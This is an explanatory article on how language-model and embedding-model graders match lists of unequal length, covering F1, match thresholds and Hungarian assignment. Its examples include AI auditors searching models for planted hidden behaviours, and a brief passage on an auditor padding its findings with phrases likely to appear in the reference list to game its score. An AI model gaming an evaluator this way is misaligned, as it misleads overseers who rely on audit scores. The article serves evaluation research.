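# How language-model graders match lists of different lengths, and where they fail

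## Grading one list against another

List grading is the scoring of a list that a system produced against a reference list of the items a correct answer should contain. Much of AI evaluation takes this form. For example, a model may answer a question that has several right answers, or search a website for security flaws. The grader then has to work out how much of the reference list the model found and how much of the model's own list is wrong. A plain text comparison fails because the two lists rarely have the same length or use the same words. Evaluators increasingly use a language model instead.

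Suppose a developer knows of three flaws in a language model: it invents citations, flatters the user, and reveals private data. The developer asks a second AI system, an auditor, to look for flaws without showing it this list. The auditor reports four findings: the model makes up references, agrees with whatever the user says, praises the user too much, and writes overlong answers. The three known flaws are the *reference list*, and the four findings are the *candidate list*.

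Scored by hand, the auditor's list has two matches. "Makes up references" matches "invents citations", and "praises the user too much" matches "flatters the user". "Agrees with whatever the user says" also describes a kind of flattery, but the auditor already has credit for that flaw, so this finding only repeats a match. "Writes overlong answers" has no counterpart among the known flaws, which makes it an *extra item*. An extra item that researchers add on purpose, to test how a grader handles it, is a *distractor*. The auditor missed the leak of private data.

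*Precision* is the share of candidate items that are right, here 2 of 4. *Recall* is the share of reference items that the candidate list found, here 2 of 3. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.50 \times 0.67}{0.50 + 0.67} \approx 0.57$$

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number than an ordinary average is, so excellent precision can't make up for poor recall. Precision of 80% with recall of 20% gives an F1 of 32%, while 50% for both gives 50%. With $k$ matched pairs, $m$ candidate items and $n$ reference items, precision is $k/m$, recall is $k/n$, and F1 is $2k/(m+n)$, or 4/7 for the auditor.

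One could dispute the hand judgment that "agrees with whatever the user says" is a repeat. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 language models and tested how often an AI investigator could find them. Their list treats flattering the user and deferring to the user as separate behaviours, and by that standard the item is a second extra rather than a repeat. The score stays at 0.57 either way, because each known flaw can earn credit only once.

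### Language models and embedding models as graders

A *language-model grader*, also called an "LLM judge" or "autograder", is a language model that an evaluator prompts to score another system's output. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a replacement for human raters of generative AI systems. An evaluator can use it to compare lists in two ways. In *whole-list grading*, one model call receives both lists and returns a score or a full matching. In *pair-by-pair grading*, each call receives one candidate item and one reference item, and ordinary software combines the answers.

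An *embedding model* does something narrower. It turns a text into a vector, a long row of numbers, in such a way that texts of similar meaning end up close together. Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give all-mpnet-base-v2 and text-embedding-3-large as examples. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

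The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but the arithmetic is the same with two. For example, the cosine of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96. Any number that measures how alike two items are is a *similarity score*. The evaluator also picks a *match threshold*, the similarity score below which two items don't count as a match.

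Embedding models are appealing largely because they are usually far smaller and cheaper to run than the language models that serve as graders. But an embedding model can't grade a list by itself. It returns vectors, and a separate algorithm has to use them to pair the lists' items and compute a score.

### Four steps in every list grader

Every list grader performs four steps, whether or not anybody can see them:

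1. Judge pairs: decide how alike a candidate item and a reference item are.
2. Pair items off: decide which candidate item goes with which reference item.
3. Deal with leftovers: decide what to do about items on either side that have no partner.
4. Give credit: turn all of this into a score.

The fourth step may include *partial credit*, a score between zero and full marks for an item or list that is partly right.

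In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) built a grader that does all four explicitly. Their benchmark has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items. One question asks which films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. The reference list is *Vaselinetjie*, *Kanarie*, *Poppie Nongena* and *Gaia*, and one model answered *Wonderlus*, *Gaia*, *Poppie Nongena* and *Vaselinetjie*. An algorithm pairs items by the words they share. A language model then marks each pair correct or incorrect, unpaired candidate items count as incorrect, and software calculates precision and recall. The model included *Wonderlus*, which was only a nominee, and missed *Kanarie*, so precision and recall are both 3/4.

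This design pairs the films before the language model judges them, mostly to save money. Comparing every film on one list with every film on the other would take 16 model calls, while judging only the pairs takes at most four. A system like this is a *hybrid grader*, in which models judge meaning and an algorithm does the pairing and counting.

In whole-list grading, by contrast, a language model receives both of the auditor's lists in one prompt and returns a single score, such as 0.6. That score depends on whether the model counts agreeing with the user as flattery, whether it gives credit for a repeat, and how much it deducts for the remark about overlong answers. The evaluator can ask for an explanation, but can't tell from the score alone which of these judgments was wrong.

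Some tasks need a step before these four because the material isn't already a list. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, used language models to look for defects in AI benchmarks and compared the findings with corrections that experts had made to 17 tasks. They first split those 17 corrections into 24 issues. A different split would have changed the length of the reference list and the recall for the same findings.

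### Why some items are always left over

Most list graders use a *one-to-one assignment*, a pairing in which each item appears at most once. Lists of $m$ and $n$ items always leave at least $|m-n|$ items without a partner, however well the grader judges meaning. The highest possible F1 is therefore twice the shorter length divided by the sum of the two lengths. An auditor that reports four findings and is graded against three known flaws can't score above 6/7, or about 0.86, even if it found all three.

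A list shorter than the reference also has a maximum F1 below 1. In another example from Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, a model gives two of the four correct answers and nothing false. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is 0.67, the highest score two items can get against four. Lists of equal length can also have unmatched items. The film lists had four items each, and one item on each list had no match.

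An evaluator can relax the one-to-one rule. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), which grades AI-written radiology reports, lets one finding match several, so "bilateral" fluid around the lungs can match separate findings for the left and the right. This handles cases where people split the same content into different numbers of findings, but it doesn't help with "writes overlong answers", which has no match under any rule. If that finding were forced to match its nearest neighbour, the grader would still have to decide how much a bad match is worth.

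*Semantic F1 Scores* (2025) criticizes the one-to-one rule for a different reason. When two predictions are equally close to one true label, the rule discards one of them, which the paper calls an unfair penalty. The auditor's two findings about flattery are a similar case. Whether the penalty is unfair seems to depend on who reads the list. A developer who must check every finding loses some time on a repeat, though probably less than on a false alarm.

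### What a leftover should cost

The choice matters a good deal. Here is the auditor's score under five rules, with the same judgments about meaning each time:

| Rule for leftovers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leftovers count against the auditor | 2/4 | 2/3 | 0.57 |
| The repeat drops out, the extra item counts | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| The repeat counts as right, the extra item as wrong | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.71 |
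| Only the missed flaw counts | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| No leftovers count | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 |

This argument is older than language models. The Message Understanding Conferences of the early 1990s tested software that read texts and filled in templates with facts, such as the partners in a joint venture, and a scoring program compared the result with an answer key that people had made. For the fifth conference, in 1993, Chinchor and Sundheim, in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, noted that the software and the key could differ in how many objects they contained, and that opinions on the right penalty varied with the application. So they reported the score both ways. In their sample report, one system has 57% recall and 49% precision when everything inside a missing or surplus object counts as an error. It has 75% and 70% when the score covers matched objects only. The number of correct entries,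 6,793, is the same in both rows. (The stricter rule was the official one.)

Recent work hasn't settled on a rule for handling differences in length. *SDR* (2026) compares ways to reward a model for writing good radiology reports. One score adds a penalty for any difference in the number of sentences between the model's report and the reference, regardless of the sentences' quality, while another lets a fixed fraction of each report go unmatched without penalty.

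An extra item can be correct. "Writes overlong answers" might be a real flaw that the developer never noticed. In security testing, a grader compares the vulnerabilities that AI agents report with a list of known ones. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Controlled to the Wild* that a finding without a match may be a real vulnerability missing from the list, and they want experts to review such findings periodically. Tu and colleagues, who look for defects in benchmarks, call the share of their findings that match a known issue "an agreement measure, not true precision", because nobody has a complete list of the defects. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran take each reference list from a single Wikipedia table, so a model loses marks for naming a valid item that the table lacks. Their questions have narrow dates and categories, which should keep this rare, but they did not check the lists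 against outside sources.

The idea of a complete reference list hardly applies to interview studies. Researchers read transcripts and group what people said into themes, and language models now do some of this work. Yi and colleagues point out that one model theme may correspond to several human themes, while some human themes have no counterpart. Besides precision, recall and F1, they propose a "novelty rate", which tracks the model themes that match no human theme. This lets researchers count extra themes without deciding in advance that they are mistakes.

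Audits of AI models can ignore wrong predictions entirely. The investigator built by Sheshadri and colleagues ends each run with ten predictions, and the run succeeds if a language model judges that any of them describes the one planted behaviour. If only one does, the run's F1 score would be 2/11, or about 0.18. Counting any match as a success suits their aim of learning which tools help an investigator find the behaviour at all. It would be a poor rule for an audit that a developer has to act on, because it doesn't penalise false alarms.

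### The claim to test

Such audits are one form of *scalable oversight*, the set of methods for supervising AI systems whose output people cannot check unaided or in full. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described the problem as using limited human oversight effectively to align the training of AI models, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) stressed supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. These audits use list graders because an auditor can produce findings faster than anyone can read them. If the grader is too lenient about extra items, an auditor that sends the developer a large number of guesses scores well, and if it is too harsh, a useful auditor scores badly.

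This section examines the hypothesis that language models are bad at grading one list against another, especially when the candidate list contains extra items, and that small embedding models do it better. No published experiment seems to have tested both kinds of grader on the same lists while adding extra items, and some indirect evidence suggests the opposite.

The claim is plausible because an embedding model processes each text separately, so the similarity between "makes up references" and "invents citations" is the same whether the auditor reported four flaws or forty. A language model that reads both lists in one prompt may score the same pair differently when the lists are longer. A language model that grades each pair in a separate call avoids this problem too, so the advantage comes from scoring pairs separately and not from the kind of model. Even then, extra items can change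 the result, because the algorithm that pairs items off may match a reference item with a similar extra item instead of the right one.

In at least one setting, language models judged meaning better than other automated methods. *IDEAlign* (2025) compared several methods with experts on two education tasks, students' mathematical reasoning and feedback on essays. Embedding-based measures often ranked pairs of texts differently from the experts. A language model that had to pick the odd one out of three texts did better, with rank correlations 9–30% higher than those of word-based and vector-based methods. This result concerns only the first step, judging meaning, and is little evidence of how well models handle extra items.

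Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report that a language model's grades correlate poorly with human grades when it judges a whole list at once. When an algorithm paired the items first and their language model judged one pair at a time, its F1 scores correlated with human F1 at 0.965 across 571 graded answers. Comparing a language model that reads whole lists with an embedding model that uses a pairing algorithm would therefore change both the model and the procedure, and if the embedding model did better, the algorithm might be the reason. A fair test would change the model while holding the procedure fixed, and then do the reverse.

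In such a test on the auditor's list, adding one distractor should lower F1 from 4/7 to 4/8, and adding a second should lower it to 4/9, or 0.44, while recall should stay at 2/3. F1 will fall faster than this if the grader starts to miss the two real matches, and it won't fall at all if the grader ignores the distractors. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran describe the second error, in which a language model that sees the full list tends to accept it as a whole when most of the items look plausible.

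## Deciding whether two items mean the same

Before a grader can pair items, it must determine which ones mean the same thing. For a single pair, such as "makes up references" and "invents citations", the result is a yes or no, or a number that a later step can convert to a yes or no. Embedding models and language models produce this result differently, and many of their typical mistakes follow from the difference.

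### Two ways to score a pair

An embedding model splits "makes up references" into words or pieces of words, computes a vector for each piece that also reflects the pieces around it, and combines these vectors, often by averaging, into one for the whole phrase. It does the same for "invents citations" in a separate run. MiniLM, a small embedding model used in several of the studies below, produces 384 numbers per text. Ordinary software then computes the cosine of the two phrases' vectors and compares it with the match threshold.

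Comparing lists by embedding takes little compute because the model runs only once per item. Matching the auditor's four findings against the developer's three known flaws takes seven model runs and twelve cosines, and the cosines require almost no compute. However, the model compresses each phrase without any information about the phrase it will be compared with. Its measure of similarity is also fixed by its training, so an evaluator can't specify that this audit treats flattering the user and deferring to the user as separate flaws.

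A language-model grader receives both items and its instructions in one prompt. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) gives a typical example. The prompt tells o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, to rate the similarity of two topics from 1 to 5, and it defines each level with examples. "Batman" and "Spider-Man" are a 2, while "Economic Inequality" and "Wealth Inequality" are a 5. When in doubt, the model should pick the lower number. The evaluator can therefore specify what counts as the same, but this method takes one call per pair, twelve for the auditor's list, and the verdict may change with the wording of the prompt.

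### Word overlap and small trained models

Counting shared words is the method that takes the least compute. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) shows how well this works in an audit of four language models that recommended films, toys and local businesses. The audit had to establish whether each recommended title existed in the catalogue. A human annotator labelled 201 titles, each shown next to eight candidate entries.

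Exact matching found only half of the titles that were in the catalogue. It fails when a model writes *Se7en* and the catalogue has "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en) (1995)". A common looser rule gives full marks whenever all the words of one title appear in the other. That rule found 95% of the catalogued titles, but it also accepted 27 of the 41 Amazon toys that the annotator had marked as missing from the catalogue. A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) with the same eight candidates did better, with an F1 of 0.904 against 0.857.

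A rule that put every title in the catalogue would get an F1 of 0.782 here, so the small gap between those two F1 scores can be misleading. Ravikumar therefore prefers net bias, the share of titles that a method puts in the catalogue minus the annotator's share. On the toys, net bias was +28 points for the word rule and −1 for the language model. The language model still misjudged 22% of the toys, but its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled. That's acceptable for estimating a rate, but much less so for list grading, where somebody may act on each match. The word rule also narrowly beat the language model on Yelp businesses.

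Small trained encoders are a middle option between word counting and a full language model. An encoder reads text and outputs a label or a score instead of writing a reply. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained one with 210 million parameters to judge whether a candidate answer is right, given the question and a reference answer. A larger language model, Nemotron-Super, supplied about a million training labels. Human annotators agreed with 97.5% of its labels on a sample.

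| Grader | MMLU (multiple choice) | HotpotQA (answers from a passage) | CoQA (answers from a passage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-matching rules | 88.1% | 75.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, no extra training | 50.2% | 70.0% | 75.2% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, trained on the same labels | 94.3% | 90.1% | 89.8% |
| Gemma-3 12B, no extra training | 98.3% | 89.6% | 90.0% |
| BERT-as-a-Judge, 210M | 98.5% | 90.8% | 88.2% |

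The small encoder performs about as well as a language model more than fifty times its size, and it needs about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor. Training seems to matter more than size, since the smallest Qwen model went from chance accuracy to 94% on MMLU after training on the same labels. However, the test labels also came from Nemotron-Super, which favours any model that has learned to reproduce its labelling patterns. Most of these questions also have one short right answer, so it is unclear whether such an encoder could match "praises the user too much" with "flatters the user".

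Still, the result matters for the hypothesis about small embedding models. A small grader may do well because it reads both items together instead of encoding each one alone, or because it was trained for the task.

### Agreement with experts

*IDEAlign* has the fullest comparison with human judgment. It used maths notes and essay feedback, some written by teachers and some by language models. Experts looked at three texts at a time and picked the odd one out, ignoring tone and length. They did this 640 times for the notes and 458 times for the feedback. Each automated method then gave the probability that each text was the odd one out.

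The score is the Hellinger distance between the experts' probabilities $p$ and the method's probabilities $q$:

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}}$$

It is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 when the two have nothing in common, so lower is better.

| Method | Maths notes | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds for every text | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Embedding model (OpenAI's ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
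| GPT-4.1, rating one pair at a time | 0.624 | 0.452 |
| GPT-4.1, picking the odd one out | 0.541 | 0.374 |

*IDEAlign* reports that the language model beat the other methods by 11% on the maths notes and 18% on the feedback. Those figures come from the last row, where GPT-4.1 saw all three texts at once. Pair-by-pair grading of lists is closer to the row above, where the language model beat the embedding model by only about 4% on the maths notes and 6% on the feedback.

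Some of this is an artefact of the scoring. Embedding models can't pick an odd one out directly, so *IDEAlign* converts pair scores into odds with the formula

$$P(A \text{ is odd}) = 1 - \frac{s_{AB} + s_{AC}}{s_{AB} + s_{AC} + s_{BC}}$$

where $s_{AB}$ is the similarity score of texts A and B. Suppose B and C have a similarity of 0.9, and A has 0.8 with each of them. The embedding model has correctly found that A is the odd one out, yet the formula gives A a probability of only 36%. If the experts all chose A, the distance is 0.632, barely better than the 0.650 for equal odds. Embedding scores tend to crowd together like this, so the formula hides some of what the models get right. (GPT-4.1's pair ratings went through the same formula, which may explain part of their poor showing as well.)

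The formula can't be the whole explanation, though. *IDEAlign* also tried removing the components that dominate all the vectors, which should spread the scores out. On the maths notes, this made all 16 embedding models worse than equal odds, so they were probably picking the wrong texts. On the feedback, one version of the procedure hurt every model and another helped them all. The top model, SimCSE, reached 0.415 and beat GPT-4.1's pair ratings, but that was the best result from many variants tried on the same data.

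GPT-4.1 achieved the 18% on the feedback with the best settings. The distance rose from 0.374 to 0.444 with more randomness in its answers, and to 0.455 with extra background information in the prompt, which is slightly worse than counting shared words.

Style seems to explain part of the embedding models' trouble. *IDEAlign* rewrote two maths notes more formally, for example by changing "10x10" to "10 multiplied by 10", while keeping the content. Five embedding models raised their similarity scores for the pair by 17% to 82%. GPT-4.1 changed its score by 5% and Claude Sonnet 4 by 2%. This is a single pair of texts, but the gap between the embedding models and the language models is large.

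Other comparisons also found that embedding models have some value but aren't reliable. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), text embedding models agreed with people's comparative judgments of similarity 57% to 69% of the time, with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large doing best.

### When shared words mislead

The texts in *IDEAlign* average about 140 words, far longer than most list items. Goel and colleagues' comparison is more relevant because it used short phrases. They gave language models hidden favourite topics, used several methods to guess them, and scored each guess against the true topic. Besides the o4-mini ratings, they computed cosine similarities with text-embedding-3-small and rescaled them to the same 1-to-5 range.

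Both graders put the guessing methods in the same overall order. For an evaluator who only wants to know which of several systems does best on average, the embedding model would have been good enough. On individual pairs the two could differ widely. These are some of the largest disagreements:

| Guess | True topic | Language model | Embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halo | Halo Effect in Marketing | 1 | 3.54 |
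| Expanding Brain Cells | Expanding Brain | 2 | 4.48 |
| Mass gatherings | Mass | 1 | 3.03 |
| Pythia | Oracle of Delphi | 5 | 2.73 |
| statistics | Confusion of Correlation and Causation | 4 | 1.63 |
| science | Unfalsifiable Claim | 4 | 1.72 |

The embedding model gives high scores to items that share words. The Pythia is a correct guess because she was the priestess who spoke as the oracle at Delphi, but the guess shares no word with the answer. Any match threshold low enough to accept it would also accept "Halo", "Mass gatherings" and "Expanding Brain Cells".

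The language model's scores aren't all clearly right either. A 4 for "science" against "Unfalsifiable Claim" is generous, especially under instructions to give the lower score when in doubt. A list grader that counted this pair as a match would reward vague guesses. Since no person labelled these pairs, the table shows where the graders disagree but not how often each is wrong.

Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, studied the same weakness with decoys. They took 500 queries from a set of competition maths problems and had two embedding models search 117,088 problems for the one with the same mathematics in different words. The collection also contained decoys, which were near-copies of each query with the mathematics changed. When the true match was heavily disguised, neither model ranked it first for any of the 500 queries. One decoy, which differed from its query only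 by a flipped inequality sign, had a cosine similarity to the query of 0.860, while the true match had 0.821. In at least 95% of the misses, the problem ranked first shared more of its wording with the query than the true match did.

Lists of model flaws can accidentally contain items with similar wording but different meanings. For example, "refuses harmful requests" and "refuses harmless requests" differ by only a few letters, but only the second is a flaw.

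Language models did better on the maths problems, but not reliably. Rashid and Kellis had three of them choose from the embedding model's top ten candidates. When the matches were lightly disguised, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the share of queries with the correct match ranked first from 12% to about 62%. When they were heavily disguised, it raised that share only from 0% to about 3%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached about 25%. The correct match was among the ten candidates for 55% of these harder queries, so the language models missed many matches they were shown.

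The decoys make this a harsh test, but Rashid and Kellis also tried descriptions of household tasks without planted decoys. The best embedding model ranked a task of the right kind first 75% of the time. When the match had to involve a different object (heating an egg instead of a potato, say), that fell to 18%, against 15% for random choice, so the model had mostly been matching the names of objects.

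A single similarity score also can't show why two texts differ. *Robusto-2* (2026) compares people's and AI models' answers to questions about driving. Cosine similarity was low both for answers about different things and for answers that contradicted each other. *Robusto-2* therefore switched to a small language model that first decides whether two answers are about the same thing and then whether they agree.

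### What else is in the prompt

A language model can use instructions and context that an embedding model can't, but this also means that irrelevant or misleading material can affect its verdict.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, tested language models as graders of entity alignment, the task of deciding whether records in two databases refer to the same thing. An alignment system had already labelled each pair of records as a match or a non-match, and the models rated from 0 to 10 how well the evidence justified that label. The probability that a correct label was rated above an incorrect one ranged from 0.12 to 0.87 across conditions, where 0.5 is chance. When the prompt left out the label and asked only whether the records matched, the models ranked true matches above non-matches with probability 0.93 to 0.95 on medical terms,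 and 0.98 to 1.00 on pairs from one of the alignment systems. Ravideshik and Kejriwal call the failure *anchor bias*, the tendency to justify a displayed label instead of checking the evidence.

The evidence for anchor bias is weaker than those figures suggest. Switching only the label moved the rating by more than two points in 53% to 99% of pairs, but a good grader should also change its rating when an incorrect label replaces a correct one. The prompt without labels also used a different question, so the improvement may not come from hiding the label. On 102 pairs that Ravideshik and Kejriwal scored themselves, the models' ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 to 0.92, which is hard to reconcile with grading that is often worse than a coin toss.

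Hiding the label doesn't prevent every mistake. When asked directly, a language model matched the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* with the film series of the same name, with a confidence of 8 out of 10, so shared names can mislead language models too. Even so, asking "do these two items match?" instead of asking whether a proposed match is correct is a simple precaution. It also suits hybrid graders, which often have an algorithm's proposed pairing but don't need to mention it in the question.

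*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) examines deliberate manipulation. The benchmark has 168 invented promotions for crypto-assets, and the grader must decide whether each one satisfies a British regulatory principle. The two principles are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to "deliver good outcomes" for customers, and a requirement that promotions be fair, clear and not misleading. Three embedding models compared each promotion with example statements of good and bad practice, and scored 50% on both principles, no better than chance. A language model that read the principle, the examples and the promotion scored 74% on the Consumer Duty and 96% on the other principle.

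Sarkar then inserted reassuring phrases such as "Client can absorb a total loss" into promotions that still broke the rules. On the Consumer Duty, the language model's accuracy fell to 27%, while the embedding models did best, at 67%. This is one of the few results in which embedding models hold up better than a language model, but it's weak evidence for using them. They had scored at chance on ordinary promotions, so they had little accuracy to lose. The test had only 28 altered promotions across both principles, and the language model still scored 92% on the other principle.

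Checking a promotion against a principle is also a different task from matching two list items, but the same worry applies. An auditor could try to raise its score by padding every finding with phrases that are likely to appear in the reference list.

### Why match thresholds are hard to set

There's no natural place for an embedding model's match threshold, and a good value for one model may be useless for another.

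*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) graded AI-generated research ideas by checking whether similar papers appeared later. It measured similarity as the cosine between embeddings from SPECTER2, a model specialised for scientific papers. Nearly all cosines for texts about AI fell between 0.91 and 0.98, so even 0.92 indicated an unusually poor match. At a threshold of 0.93, almost every idea matched some paper, and the better of two idea generators scored only 1.1 times as high as the other. At 0.965, it scored 3.8 times as high. Jiang chose 0.96 because it separated the two generators well and still left enough matches to analyse. This is a sensible way to get a clear result, but it doesn't establish which matches a researcher would accept.

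A threshold can still separate matches from non-matches when scores are crowded. If true matches always scored 0.97 and everything else 0.93, a threshold of 0.95 would work perfectly. Errors occur when the two groups overlap, and crowding makes this worse in practice because small disturbances can push a pair across the threshold. For example, Rashid and Kellis ran the same Qwen embedding model on two different servers and got slightly different vectors for the same texts. For 18 of the 500 heavily disguised problems, this difference determined whether the right answer ranked in the top ten.

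The benchmark on financial promotions shows both problems. MiniLM's raw scores all lay between 0.476 and 0.522. To calculate each score, Sarkar subtracts a promotion's average cosine with the bad examples from its average cosine with the good ones, then passes the difference through the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. This formula causes some of the narrow range, since even a difference of 1 would give only 0.73. The scores imply differences from about −0.10 to +0.09.

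Sarkar tried to spread out the scores by fitting a curve to 20 labelled promotions. For MiniLM the fitted slope was about −773, so a change of 0.01 in the raw score would move the verdict from near-certain approval to near-certain rejection or back. Because the slope was negative, promotions closer to the good examples were rated less likely to comply. All three embedding models had an accuracy of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67, which a grader would get by approving everything when half the promotions comply. A better threshold wouldn't have fixed this, because the probability that a compliant promotion outscored a non-compliant one, which doesn't depend on any threshold, was between 0.17 and 0.61.

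A cosine threshold that works for one task may not work for another, even with the same model and source material. *From Small to Large* (2026) used MiniLM to check a language-model grader on medical exam questions. When language models answered the questions, the answers that the grader marked wrong had an average cosine of 0.284 with the correct answer, while the rest averaged 0.695. When the models tried to reconstruct the exam questions, failures averaged 0.431 and successes averaged 0.571. A threshold of 0.4 would reject the average wrong answer but accept the average failed reconstruction.

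Cosines did better in *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), which used them to tell whether two solutions to a competition maths problem took the same approach. A language model from another family agreed with the cosines on 84% of the sampled pairs. It judged 91% of the low-similarity pairs different but only 77% of the high-similarity pairs the same, so a low cosine was more reliable evidence than a high one. The sample left out the middle third of each problem's pairs by similarity, where most of the hard decisions would be.

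Language-model graders have thresholds as well, though they're easier to overlook. On Goel and colleagues' scale, "Jazz Documentaries" and "Jazz Education" scored 3, and "Art Exhibitions" and "Artistic Expression" scored 4. The evaluator has to decide whether either pair counts as a match. A threshold of 4 would also match "science" with "Unfalsifiable Claim". Asking for a yes or no doesn't remove the problem, because the model applies its own threshold.

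The best way to set the match threshold is probably to label pairs of items from the same kind of list as those being graded, including many near misses, and choose a threshold that keeps false matches acceptably rare. How rare they need to be depends on the length of the lists.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a grader wrongly matches 2% of unrelated pairs, which sounds respectable. The auditor from the earlier example never noticed that the model reveals private data. Now it adds 20 unrelated findings to its report. If the errors are independent, the chance that none of the 20 falsely matches "reveals private data" is

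$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

The auditor therefore has a one-in-three chance of getting credit for a flaw it didn't find. Its true recall is 2/3, or 0.67, but its expected measured recall is about 0.78. A one-to-one assignment stops the grader from matching one finding to several flaws, but it doesn't prevent this false credit.

| Extra items | No false match, 2% error rate | 0.5% error rate | 0.1% error rate |
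|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 67% | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 78% | 95% |
| 100 | 13% | 61% | 90% |

These are the chances for one reference item. The calculation is the same for an embedding model with a threshold, a small trained encoder, or a language model that grades each pair in a separate call. Scoring pairs separately doesn't help, because every extra item adds another chance of a false match. Jiang, for example, compared each research idea with 27,589 papers. With that many papers, even one false match per 10,000 pairs would give an idea a 94% chance of matching at least one paper by accident.

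An error rate of 2% is plausible. Ravikumar's figures imply that the language model accepted 8 of the 72 titles that weren't in the catalogue, after comparing each with eight candidates. That's roughly 1.5% per comparison if the errors are spread evenly over the candidates. Those candidates were the closest lookalikes in the catalogue, so random extra items should cause fewer errors. But an auditor's extra findings are rarely random, since they're usually about the same model and often about similar behaviour.

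Real errors aren't independent either. A grader might wrongly match a vague reference item such as "gives unhelpful answers" to a dozen extra findings, but match "reveals private data" to none. For the same average error rate, this clustering leaves more reference items without a false match than the table suggests, and concentrates the false matches on a few badly worded items. Rewriting those items may help more than changing the model.

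With 20 independent extra items, the error rate has to be under about 0.26% to keep the chance of a false match below 5%. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take nearly 1,200 unrelated pairs without a mistake, far more than the 201 titles that Ravikumar's annotator labelled. A stricter threshold would lower the error rate, but it would also reject more true matches that share no words, such as "Pythia" and "Oracle of Delphi".

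## Pairing items when one list is longer

After scoring every pair, a grader has to decide which pairs to keep. The table below shows invented similarity scores for the auditor's report, with the developer's known flaws in the rows and the auditor's findings in the columns. The match threshold is 0.5.

| | Makes up references | Agrees with whatever the user says | Praises the user too much | Writes overlong answers |
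|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents citations | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Flatters the user | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Reveals private data | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The same table can produce three different F1 scores:

- **0.57** if each item can have only one partner and pairs below the threshold don't count. There are two matches, so F1 is 4/7.
- **0.71** if every finding with a score above the threshold counts as right. Precision is then 3/4 and recall is 2/3.
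- **0.86** if every known flaw must take a partner. "Reveals private data" then takes "writes overlong answers", its best option at 0.28, and F1 is 6/7.

The 0.86 is clearly wrong because it credits the auditor with a leak it never reported. The choice between 0.57 and 0.71 depends on how much a repeat should lower the score.

### The assignment problem

Finding the best one-to-one pairing is a standard mathematical task, the *assignment problem*. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity of reference item $i$ and candidate item $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the grader pairs them and 0 if it doesn't. The goal is to choose the $x_{ij}$ so as to

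$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j} x_{ij} \le 1 \text{ for every } i, \quad \sum_{i} x_{ij} \le 1 \text{ for every } j$$

The two conditions limit each item to one partner. In the auditor's table, the highest possible total is 0.82 + 0.74 + 0.28 = 1.84. A person could find this total by hand, since there are only 24 ways to pair each of the three known flaws with a different finding. With ten known flaws and twenty findings, there are about 670 billion ways.

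*The Hungarian method for the assignment problem* (Kuhn, 1955) describes the task as assigning people to jobs so that the sum of their performance scores is as large as possible, and gives a fast way to do it. The name honours two Hungarian mathematicians, Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry, whose ideas the method uses. As Kuhn later recounted, François Ollivier discovered in 2005 that Carl Jacobi, who died in 1851, had already found essentially the same algorithm.

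### Why taking the best pair first can fail

A simpler method is *greedy pairing*. The grader pairs the two items with the highest score in the table, sets them aside, and repeats this with the remaining items. On the auditor's table, this gives the same pairs as the best assignment.

It can fail when one finding is broad enough to match two flaws. Suppose the developer lists flattery and deference as separate flaws, and the auditor reports two findings:

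| | Tells users what they want to hear | Praises the user too much |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters the user | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Defers to the user | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Greedy pairing takes the 0.90 pair first. This leaves "defers to the user" with "praises the user too much" at 0.30, which is below the threshold, so only one match is valid and F1 is 0.5. The best assignment uses a pair for flattery that scores 0.05 lower, so that deference can be paired with the broad finding. This raises the total from 1.20 to 1.65, and both pairs are valid, so F1 is 1.

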